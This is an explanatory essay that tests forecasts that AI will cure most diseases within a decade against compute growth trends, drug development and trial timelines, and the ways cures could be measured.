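# Exponential AI progress and forecasts of curing disease within five to ten years

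## Exponential growth and how a medicine reaches patients

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). Dattani and Trefethen open an episode of *Hard Drugs*, their podcast on medical innovation, with a similar remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei also describes AI progress as exponential. At Davos in January 2026 he said that an exponential seems to move very slowly, speeds up a little, "and then it just zooms past you" (Fortune, 2026). Judging whether the growth trends in AI support the forecast about disease takes some arithmetic about growth and some knowledge of how medicines are developed.

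### Growth by a constant factor

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and linearly when it adds the same amount. If two quantities start at 1, and one multiplies by five each year while the other adds four, both reach 5 after one year. After five years, the first is 3,125 and the second is 21. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that pays 2% a year.

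The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, and it follows directly from the yearly factor. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* months it has multiplied by *g* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 / log₂(*g*)

where log₂(*g*) is the number of doublings that fit into one year's growth. For fivefold growth that number lies between two doublings (a factor of 4) and three (a factor of 8), at about 2.32. Twelve months divided by 2.32 is about 5.2 months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI*, reports exactly this pair of figures, fivefold a year and 5.2 months, for the computing used to train leading language models since 2020.

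| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 7.6× | 58× |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× | about 9.8 million× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× | 10 billion× |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor become very large over a decade, so extending a trend that far depends heavily on the factor staying constant, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

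The "zoom" in Amodei's description needs careful reading, because an exponential curve has no point at which it takes off. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, the most recent year always accounts for four fifths of its level, so the curve looks flat in the past and steep at the end whichever year one stops at. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the same curve is a straight line. Feeling that a takeoff is about to happen is therefore no evidence that it is. The remark makes more sense if there is a fixed threshold, such as the level at which a model can do a scientist's job. A quantity that grows fivefold a year and stands at 1% of a threshold will cross it in less than three years, and will look far from it for most of that time. This applies to medicine only if such a threshold exists and the quantity that is growing is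 the one that has to cross it.

### What goes into an AI model

Training compute has the clearest record of exponential growth. It is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a program gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the blog Inside Privacy. A person doing one operation per second would need about three billion billion years to do that many.

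More compute lets a developer train a bigger network, train it on more examples, or both, and models trained this way have so far tended to perform better. Developers also find better network designs, better ways of adjusting the weights and better training data, each of which can bring a model to the same level of performance with fewer operations. The fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability is called algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the compute needed falls threefold each year. A model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would then take about 1,000 of the same chips two years later, because the compute needed would have fallen ninefold.

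A better algorithm can substitute for a bigger data center, and the two gains multiply. A company with five times the compute and a method three times as efficient can train as if it had fifteen times the compute and the old method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. One comparison between two companies' models is weak evidence for a general rate of algorithmic progress, because xAI may have used its compute less efficiently.

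It is also less clear that algorithms improve by a constant factor each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few rare changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Long stretches of small refinements separated these changes. A yearly factor averages over the jumps, so it is a weaker guide to next year's progress than it would be if the gains had been steady.

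### How a medicine gets made

A medicine usually begins with a target, the molecule or process in the body that the drug is meant to change. Researchers look for targets in sources such as genetic studies that link a gene variant to the risk of a disease and measurements of which genes are unusually active in sick tissue. The NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, describes targets as proteins, genes or RNAs. For a target to be usable, it says, a drug must be able to reach it, binding to it must cause a biological response, and researchers must be able to measure that response both in the laboratory and in a living body. A poor choice of target can go unnoticed for a long time, because a molecule may hit its target perfectly and still have no effect on the disease.

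The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. *Understand The R&D Process*, a guide from NCATS, another part of the National Institutes of Health, describes the classic approach, in which researchers screen large numbers of compounds against the target and narrow the promising ones to a handful of lead candidates. Chemists then alter the candidates to make them more potent, easier to absorb or simpler to manufacture. A compound must do more than bind to the target. According to *Step 1*, a guide by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, developers also study how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a promising compound, what dose works best, and how it interacts with other drugs.

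Drugs are often discovered in a different order. Dattani and Trefethen describe xanomeline, which researchers tested against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s. It did little for cognitive decline, but it unexpectedly reduced patients' hallucinations and delusions, which suggested a use in schizophrenia. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, and its developers shelved it. Other researchers later worked out that it caused these side effects because it acts on muscarinic receptors, a type of protein on nerve cells, and the gut has very similar receptors. Adding a second drug, trospium, which blocks the receptors outside the brain, kept most of the benefit and removed much of the harm, and the pair became an approved schizophrenia treatment. The search for artemisinin, a malaria drug, relied even less on theory. The Chinese scientist Tu Youyou combed through more than 2,000 traditional recipes,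 picked out a few hundred and tested dozens. Understanding a disease is evidently one of several ways to find a drug, and all of them require experiments.

Before anyone gives a new compound to people, its developer tests it on cells and animals. The FDA writes in *The Drug Development Process* that these tests answer basic questions about safety. They can show, for example, which organs the compound damages and at what dose. In the United States, the developer must then send the FDA the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the human studies. The agency can put the studies on hold if they would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

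The FDA's *Step 3* describes three phases of human testing. A Phase 1 trial gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. For cancer drugs, the participants are patients. Phase 2 tests the drug in as many as several hundred people who have the disease. It looks for signs of benefit and collects more safety data, but its results are used mainly to design Phase 3, because a trial of this size usually cannot prove that a drug works. Phase 3, which is meant to provide that proof, enrolls roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. It normally compares those who receive the drug with a control group who do not, since many patients get better or worse on their own.

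Enrolling more people also makes rare side effects easier to detect. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,000. If 100 people take it in a trial, the chance that at least one will have the reaction is less than 10%. If 3,000 people take it, the chance is about 95%. Better analysis of the smaller trial can't reveal a reaction that never happened in it, although a good enough theory of the drug might have allowed researchers to predict the danger beforehand.

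A regulator then reviews the evidence to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The FDA's *Step 4* describes how separate specialists examine the clinical and animal data, and how inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld results. Under its older guidance, the FDA expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary, set out a new default of one such trial plus other kinds of supporting evidence in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Reviewers also check the label that tells doctors how to use the drug, and whether the factory can reliably produce the right substance at the right strength and purity, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

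After a drug is approved, companies still have to manufacture it and get it to patients. They can make small-molecule drugs, which usually come as pills, very cheaply. Antibodies and gene-editing therapies are much harder to produce and to get to everyone who needs them. Someone also has to diagnose the patient, pay for the drug and administer it, while the regulator keeps watching for harms that the trials were too small or too short to reveal.

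### Five links from computing power to health

Put together, the argument from AI's growth to the end of most disease has five links:

1. Inputs grow. Companies train models with more compute and better algorithms each year.
2. Capability follows. The models become able to do harder and longer scientific work.
3. Discovery speeds up. Researchers, or the models themselves, find targets and good molecules faster.
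4. Tested medicines follow. More candidates get through trials and review, and they do so sooner.
5. Disease falls. Patients receive the medicines, and fewer people are ill or die.

The unit of measurement changes at every step, from arithmetic operations to scores on tests of ability, then to discoveries, approvals, and finally cases and deaths. No formula converts one unit into the next, so researchers have to measure how much of the growth at one step carries over to the next. A steep curve at one step is compatible with almost any curve at the following one.

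While training compute was growing fivefold a year, Epoch AI's index of model capability rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, as would happen if multiplying the inputs by a given factor always added the same number of points. Epoch constructed the scale, so 14 points may still represent a great deal of new ability. The fivefold figure therefore measures growth in computing, and growth in ability has to be measured separately.

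More capable AI does not translate directly into faster discovery, because thinking is only one part of research. Amodei himself makes this point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on the benefits of advanced AI, where he compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use without enough planes. Experiments also take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would double the pace. Further improvements in the AI would help only if they shortened the wait. Amodei expects that better AI would do this by inventing quicker experiments and better measuring tools.

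Skeptics can point out that while computing became exponentially cheaper for decades under Moore's law, drug development became harder and more expensive, a trend jokingly called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward). Exponential progress in computing has thus already failed once to carry over to medicine. The precedent matters less if Amodei is right about what is new. Earlier computers mostly analyzed data for biologists, while he envisions AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them. But growth in compute does not establish that AI will have these abilities or be used this way.

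Faster discovery produces more drug candidates, but they must still pass clinical trials before they become medicines. If trials are the bottleneck, more candidates will mainly mean a longer queue. But Amodei argues that many trials are large and slow because the drugs being tested barely work, so a drug with a large, obvious effect would need less time in trials. If he is right, the quality of the drugs AI discovers matters at least as much as their number, and only results in patients can show how good they are.

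A disease can remain largely in place even as more medicines for it are approved. According to Amodei, the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months. A hundred more like it would not amount to a cure. Even an excellent medicine doesn't help people it never reaches. Trefethen observes that antibiotics and childhood vaccines have already dealt with some of humanity's worst health problems, "in rich countries at least", and Amodei accepts that completely eradicating infectious diseases would depend on poverty and inequality as well as on biology.

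## What has been forecast, and how to make it checkable

Amodei first made a forecast about the speed of research. Within about two years, he was forecasting that diseases would disappear, which is the last step in the chain from computing power to health and requires every earlier step to succeed. The wording of each version matters because the early one includes a condition that the latest one omits.

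### From faster research to vanished diseases

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin when someone builds what he calls "powerful AI", which would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and could work on its own, in millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set timing aside for the rest of the essay.

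He also listed what the compressed century might bring, while warning that the list was "not based on any rigorous methodology" and would almost certainly be wrong in its details. His forecasts differ considerably by disease. For cancer, he thought deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult kinds remaining. He expected researchers to find a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but thought the damage in people who already have it might be very hard to reverse. Heart disease appears only in a catch-all group of conditions for which he expected "improved treatment". He guessed that most mental illness "can probably be cured".

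Hassabis made his forecast in April 2025 on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. According to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), he was asked whether AI could end all disease. He called this "within reach" and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." This is much looser than the headline. He also said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long the whole path to an approved drug takes, including human trials, so faster design would remove only part of that time.

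Amodei gave his own forecast on the same program. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), summarizes the interview: if AI works alongside top scientists, medicine could advance ten times as fast, and AI might help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. According to another Chinese report, 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), Amodei responded to the news by saying that curing most diseases in the next five to ten years sounds hard to achieve, but could happen if AI is applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. This condition is about how widely people use AI, while his 2024 condition was about how capable the AI is.

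The boldest version came on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors before its stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a promotional video, Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He attached no condition to that date. His next sentence begins "I think if we do this right", but it is about an "age of miracles" in general. In the 2024 essay he had expressed a similar idea as a hope for the next generation rather than a forecast with a deadline. He hoped that when his friends' children grow up, disease will sound to them the way smallpox or bubonic plague sounds to people today.

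Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in a letter to the same investors. Constantin quotes them as saying that AI will greatly speed up progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The passages she quotes give no date, and their list leaves out mental illness.

| Forecast | What would happen | Condition | Implied deadline |
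|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress | Powerful AI exists | 5 to 10 years after it arrives; 2031 to 2036 if it arrived in 2026 |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of all disease | None stated | About 2035 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures for most diseases | AI used at every stage of research and development | September 2031 to September 2036 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four named diseases become "relics of the past" | None attached to the date | Before November 2036 |
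| Anthropic's founders, 2026 | Much faster progress, "potentially" cures | None stated | None |

Amodei's outer date has hardly moved. In 2024 he imagined his whole list coming true "7-12 years from now", which also gives 2031 to 2036, but he said that would result from an aggressive timeline, with powerful AI arriving within about two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. If it arrives in one to two years, adding 5 to 10 years gives 2032 to 2038, but if it is further out, the forecast has no deadline.

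So 2036, once the optimistic case, is now the forecast itself. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the essay's forecast would come due between 2035 and 2040. In 2037 Amodei could then fairly say that the essay's forecast had not yet failed, but he could not say the same of the video's.

### The dispute of November 2026

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), some medical experts accepted that AI could become important in fighting cancer and Alzheimer's, but saw no chance of a complete cure in ten years because trials take so long. In *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Shrivastav writes that drug company executives similarly argue that AI cannot bypass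 development, trials and approval.

The argument from trials makes Lauterbach's "impossible" easier to defend for Alzheimer's than for some individual cancers. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so to show that a drug prevents it, researchers have to follow healthy people until enough of those without the drug fall ill. A preventive drug would have to enter such a trial within the next few years to have any effect on the disease by 2036. For a cancer that usually kills within a year, a trial of a very good drug could show a difference in deaths quite soon.

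In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, points out that cancer is more than one disease, so a single breakthrough would not end it. He thinks it will take more than a decade to eradicate, and he calls a quick cure for mental illness "absolute fantasy". Amodei had partly conceded the point about cancer in 2024, when he called it extremely varied and probably the hardest disease on his list to eliminate. Marcus also compares Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. The comparison is poor because Holmes misrepresented what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei's prediction about future machines could be badly wrong without being fraudulent.

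Much of the other reaction concerned motive. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that using such a claim to sell shares reeks "of desperation", TechSpot reports. In early November Fortune wrote of a potential stock market listing that would value the whole company at $2 trillion, though only a small part of its shares would be on sale. MedCity News observed that drug companies would be a huge new group of customers and would help the pitch to investors. Anthropic also has a direct stake in drug development. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organizations that develop medicines, and drug discovery programs of its own. Hassabis has a similar interest, since he founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

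Anthropic also has a public relations motive. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expects its health work to improve public opinion of AI and tells potential investors so. That same month, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is closer to a cliché than an inspiration and that most people find it deceptive, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026). He said the best way to persuade skeptics would be to actually cure cancer.

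The drug industry also has interests on both sides. A company that sells lifelong treatments could lose revenue to a one-time cure, and established companies benefit if everyone believes that only they can get a drug through trials. But the same companies would gain enormously from cheaper and faster development, and many are buying AI to get it. Bristol Myers Squibb, one of Anthropic's partners, aims to cut its development cycle times by 30% with AI, and its chief executive told MedCity News that it was well on its way to beating that target. A 30% cut would turn ten years into seven, which is a big gain for a drug company but far from a tenfold speedup.

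None of this shows who is right. Someone with shares to sell has a reason to make an optimistic forecast whether or not it is true, so the fact that he makes it is weak evidence that it is true and no evidence that it is false. Amodei published the main argument two years before the share sale, which suggests that he didn't invent it for the sale, although Anthropic already depended on investors in 2024. Fortune (2026) sensibly called another of his essays partly a marketing message without accusing him of insincerity.

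### What "cure" can mean

Amodei and his critics were partly arguing about different things. The experts in TechSpot's account denied that a *complete* cure would come in ten years, but Amodei's 2024 essay promised one for almost none of the items on its list. The meaning of "cure" also depends on the type of disease.

Cure is easiest to define for infections. A patient is cured when the virus, bacterium or parasite is gone from the body and does not come back after treatment stops. By this standard, modern drugs cure most people with hepatitis C, but HIV drugs are not a cure because the virus returns if the patient stops taking them. Curing patients does not eradicate a disease, however. Malaria drugs work, but people in affected regions catch malaria again. Amodei also distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating a disease, and he notes that a single-dose malaria vaccine would make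 eradication much easier.

Nobody can check that every cancer cell in a patient is gone. Doctors speak of remission when they can no longer detect the disease, and they become more confident as the years pass without a relapse. Statisticians can call a group of patients cured once its members die at the same rate as other people of their age. The more familiar measure, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whenever doctors find it. If they find it at 67, he survives three years after diagnosis. If a better scan finds it at 64, he survives six and counts as a five-year survivor. AI may well improve diagnosis, so it could raise survival figures in this way. Earlier diagnosis alone would not change death rates in the whole population.

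For chronic diseases, "cured" and "well treated" are easy to confuse. A person whose blood pressure stays normal thanks to a daily pill is protected from much of the harm but still has the condition. A stricter standard would require the person to stay healthy after treatment ends, and an even stricter one would require the body to repair existing damage, such as the scar a heart attack leaves in the heart muscle. A cure for mental illness is harder to verify because doctors diagnose it mainly from symptoms and behavior and have no equivalent of a virus test. A reasonable standard for depression is lasting recovery without continued treatment. Amodei writes that most mental illness can probably be cured, but then explains that conditions such as depression and schizophrenia could be "very effectively treated", which is a lower standard.

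Ageing does not belong in a test of the ten-year forecast. It has no healthy state for a patient to return to, so "curing" it can only mean slowing, stopping or reversing it. Amodei suggests that the compressed century could double the human lifespan to 150, but nobody will be able to confirm that by 2036, when a person who is 75 today will be 85. Researchers could check whether death rates at each age have dropped, or use biomarkers, which are measurements such as blood tests that stand in for ageing. Amodei says that reliable biomarkers may be the most important missing piece, because a drug could improve a poor marker without slowing ageing.

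### Three claims that can be checked

"AI will cure most diseases" covers at least three claims, and each could be true while the next is false. Checking them requires a fixed list of diseases, so that nobody can choose the successes afterwards. One option is the 20 diseases that currently cause the greatest loss of healthy life worldwide, excluding injuries. Health statisticians measure this loss in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of full health lost to early death or illness. This measure suits mental illness much better than a count of deaths, since depression does far more harm than death records show. "Most" would then mean at least 11 of the 20. Cancers should be listed by type, which answers Marcus's objection. Other people could reasonably choose different thresholds from the ones below, but the thresholds have to be chosen in advance.

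| Claim | Indicator | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Promising treatments exist for most major diseases | For at least 11 of the 20, a new treatment has halved the main harm in a randomized trial, compared with the best care of 2026 | End of 2031 |
| Such treatments are approved | For at least 11 of the 20, the US or European regulator has approved a treatment that meets the same standard | September 2036 |
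| Deaths and disability have collapsed | Healthy life lost to these diseases, adjusted for age, is 95% below its 2025 level | Figures for 2036 |

The claim about promising treatments needs the strictest wording because it is already true if read loosely. Companies have experimental drugs for nearly every major disease, and they call most of them promising. Requiring a randomized trial rules out computer predictions and results in mice. The "main harm" would be death for most cancers, heart attacks and death for heart disease, and developing dementia for Alzheimer's. The test is lenient, because halving that harm is well short of a cure. The date is the early end of Amodei's September range, and it leaves about five years for larger trials and review. If this claim comes true and the others fail, the founders will have been right that AI could bring cures "within reach".

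Counting approvals alone would be a bad test of the second claim, because many approved drugs bring only a small benefit. The approved treatment has to meet the same standard of benefit. This claim comes closest to what Amodei said in September 2026, if one reads "cure" generously. The claim does not cover whether patients can get the treatment.

The third claim is the one in the video. Its 95% comes from Amodei's figure for cancer, and a much lower number would not fit the phrase "relics of the past". He notes that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, but it is still among the world's biggest killers. Adjusting for age means calculating the rate as if the population's mix of ages had stayed the same, so that an ageing population does not hide progress.

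A 95% fall in the cancer death rate over ten years would require a drop of about 26% every year. By Amodei's account, the rate has been dropping by about 2% a year for decades. If that continues for ten years without any help from powerful AI, the rate will be 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 of its present level, a fall of 18%. Even a century at 2% a year would lower it by only 87%, so a compressed 21st century that merely sped up the existing decline would not quite deliver the 95% he thought possible. A fall of 50% by 2036 would miss the forecast by a wide margin but would still be more than three times as fast as the existing decline.

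A collapse by 2036 also requires the other two claims to come true early. If a treatment takes three years after approval to reach most patients, regulators must approve it by 2033 for the 2036 figures to show its full effect. The wait would be longer in poor countries. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, so it is fairest to test his forecast in rich countries first and report the world figure separately. Statisticians need time to collect and publish the data, so a verdict on the 2036 figures probably won't come before 2038.

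## Measuring the growth of computing power

Amodei's latest deadline is November 2036, ten years from now. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until then, developers will train models with almost ten million times as much compute as they use today. Whether that can happen depends on what has produced the growth so far and how long anyone can pay for it.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

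The dashboard that Epoch AI updated in November 2026 gives these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× |

The numbers are reasonably consistent. A developer who spends 3.5 times as much, on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, gets about 5.2 times the compute. This is only a weak check, since the cost and compute estimates both rely on data about chips and training times.

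Few developers publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods, of which the preferred one is counting operations. When a language model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Adjusting the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

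The other main method estimates training compute from the hardware. OpenAI said it trained an early image model, ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips that can each do 125 trillion operations per second. Chips in large training runs typically reach only 30% to 50% of their top speed. At 30%, training ImageGPT took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If a company reveals too little for either method, Epoch AI can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't show whether more compute produces better scores, because they assume it does. *Estimation* gives the figure for GPT-4 as an example of an even rougher, "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

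Errors like these have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate. Fivefold annual growth over six years multiplies compute by about 15,600. If every estimate for the newest models were three times too high and the oldest ones were right, the true rate would still be 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. In 2024, it had found growth of four to five times a year in each of four groupings of models, so the trend does not depend much on the choice of models.

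A bigger problem is that public data on training compute is scarce for the leading models, where it matters most. In a mid-2025 list of models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from test scores. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use a lot of compute while answering, so a high score no longer indicates how much went into training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth is therefore largely an extrapolation for the leading models of late 2026.

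Indirect evidence suggests that growth has continued. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that computing power grew 17-fold in those two years, or about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. These totals include compute used for experiments and for answering customers, so they don't show the size of any one training run, but they make it unlikely that training compute has stalled.

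### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can get more training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the combined growth, faster chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, which is below the 4.2-fold growth measured directly because some of the data is missing for many models.

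The third of the growth that came from longer runs has to end. A developer who starts later can use newer chips and better algorithms, and may finish with a better model on the same day. Epoch AI assumed that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which makes a day of training 4.05 times as productive after a year's wait. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a fixed date and starts training *L* years before it. What it gets for its money is then proportional to

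*L* × 4.05⁻ᴸ

A longer run has more days but must start earlier, on older technology, so the first factor rises with *L* and the second falls. Their product is largest when *L* = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch also estimates 8.6 months, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 months. Faster technical progress shortens the ideal run.

Since 2020, the training runs of leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, mentions recent reports that training times for leading models had settled at about two months.

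Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates how much computing power past models could have used if every training run had lasted exactly one year. With run length held constant, computing power grows 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3) instead of 4.8-fold. That difference compounds to a factor of almost 8 over five years and 58 over ten.

Companies could make up for it by adding chips faster. They can build larger data centers or spread one run across several, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But the computing power behind leading training runs was already growing 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips (2.3-fold). If the computing power used in these runs grows much faster than the stock, each new run takes a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't go above 100%.

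### Ten more years of growth

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the cost of a run keeps growing 3.5-fold, that cost will rise about 525-fold in five years and 276,000-fold in ten. A leading run that costs $1 billion now, an illustrative round number, would cost $525 billion in year five and $276 trillion in year ten. The year-ten figure is more than twice what the world economy now produces in a year. These figures understate the spending required, because Epoch AI counts only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up, and someone has to buy the whole data center.

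The table compares this with slower growth. The costs in the lower three rows are based on the assumption that chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year.

| Growth in training compute | After 5 years | After 10 years | Cost of a $1 billion run in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, the trend since 2020 | 3,125× | 9.8 million× | $276 trillion |
| 3.2× a year, if runs stop getting longer | 336× | 113,000× | $2.1 trillion |
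| 2.5× a year, as fast as chip sales | 98× | 9,500× | $177 billion |
| 1.49× a year, if spending per run stays flat | 7× | 54× | $1 billion |

Fivefold annual growth therefore cannot continue for a decade in anything like today's economy. To keep even the year-ten run under $1 trillion, the cost of a run could at most double each year, so sustaining fivefold growth would require performance per dollar to improve 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. The alternative is that AI makes the economy grow faster than any country's ever has. Amodei may believe something like that, but anyone who relies on it has assumed much of what the compute trend was supposed to demonstrate.

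The compute behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would still bring nearly the same increase again over the next decade, at a cost that a few very rich companies might conceivably pay. Algorithmic progress would add to that. One can therefore expect much more capable AI by 2036 without assuming that the top row of the table will come true.

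### Why the bend is hard to see

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, a quantity *x* approaches a ceiling *K*, and its growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

When *x* is a tiny fraction of *K*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the quantity grows exponentially at the rate *r*. The curve at that stage gives almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

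A quantity that starts out growing about fivefold a year and levels off as it nears a ceiling might multiply by 4.9, 4.6, 3.6, 2.1 and 1.3 over five successive years. After the first two years it has reached only 10% of its ceiling, and both growth factors are well within the four-to-six range that Epoch gives for training compute. Three years later it is at 93% and has almost stopped growing. An analyst with noisy data might notice the slowdown only in the third or fourth year.

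Analysts can detect a slowdown by tracking the yearly growth factor rather than the total, or equivalently by plotting the total on a logarithmic scale and checking whether the line flattens. One slow year isn't enough to show a lasting slowdown. For example, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 because of a gap between two products, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

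It is likewise hard to tell from chip sales alone whether growth is slowing for good or only pausing. Sales growth fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, but companies rushed to buy chips in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. In its October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but adds that the slowdown "is not statistically significant" and may be another lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July. It is more informative to ask what could stop the growth and how close each obstacle is.

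### The case for growth until 2030

*AI in 2030* examines power, chips, data and money, and concludes that training compute can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest runs would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for a run that size. Yet 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. From mid-2025, fivefold annual growth would reach it in late 2028, and even 3.2-fold annual growth would reach it in early 2030.

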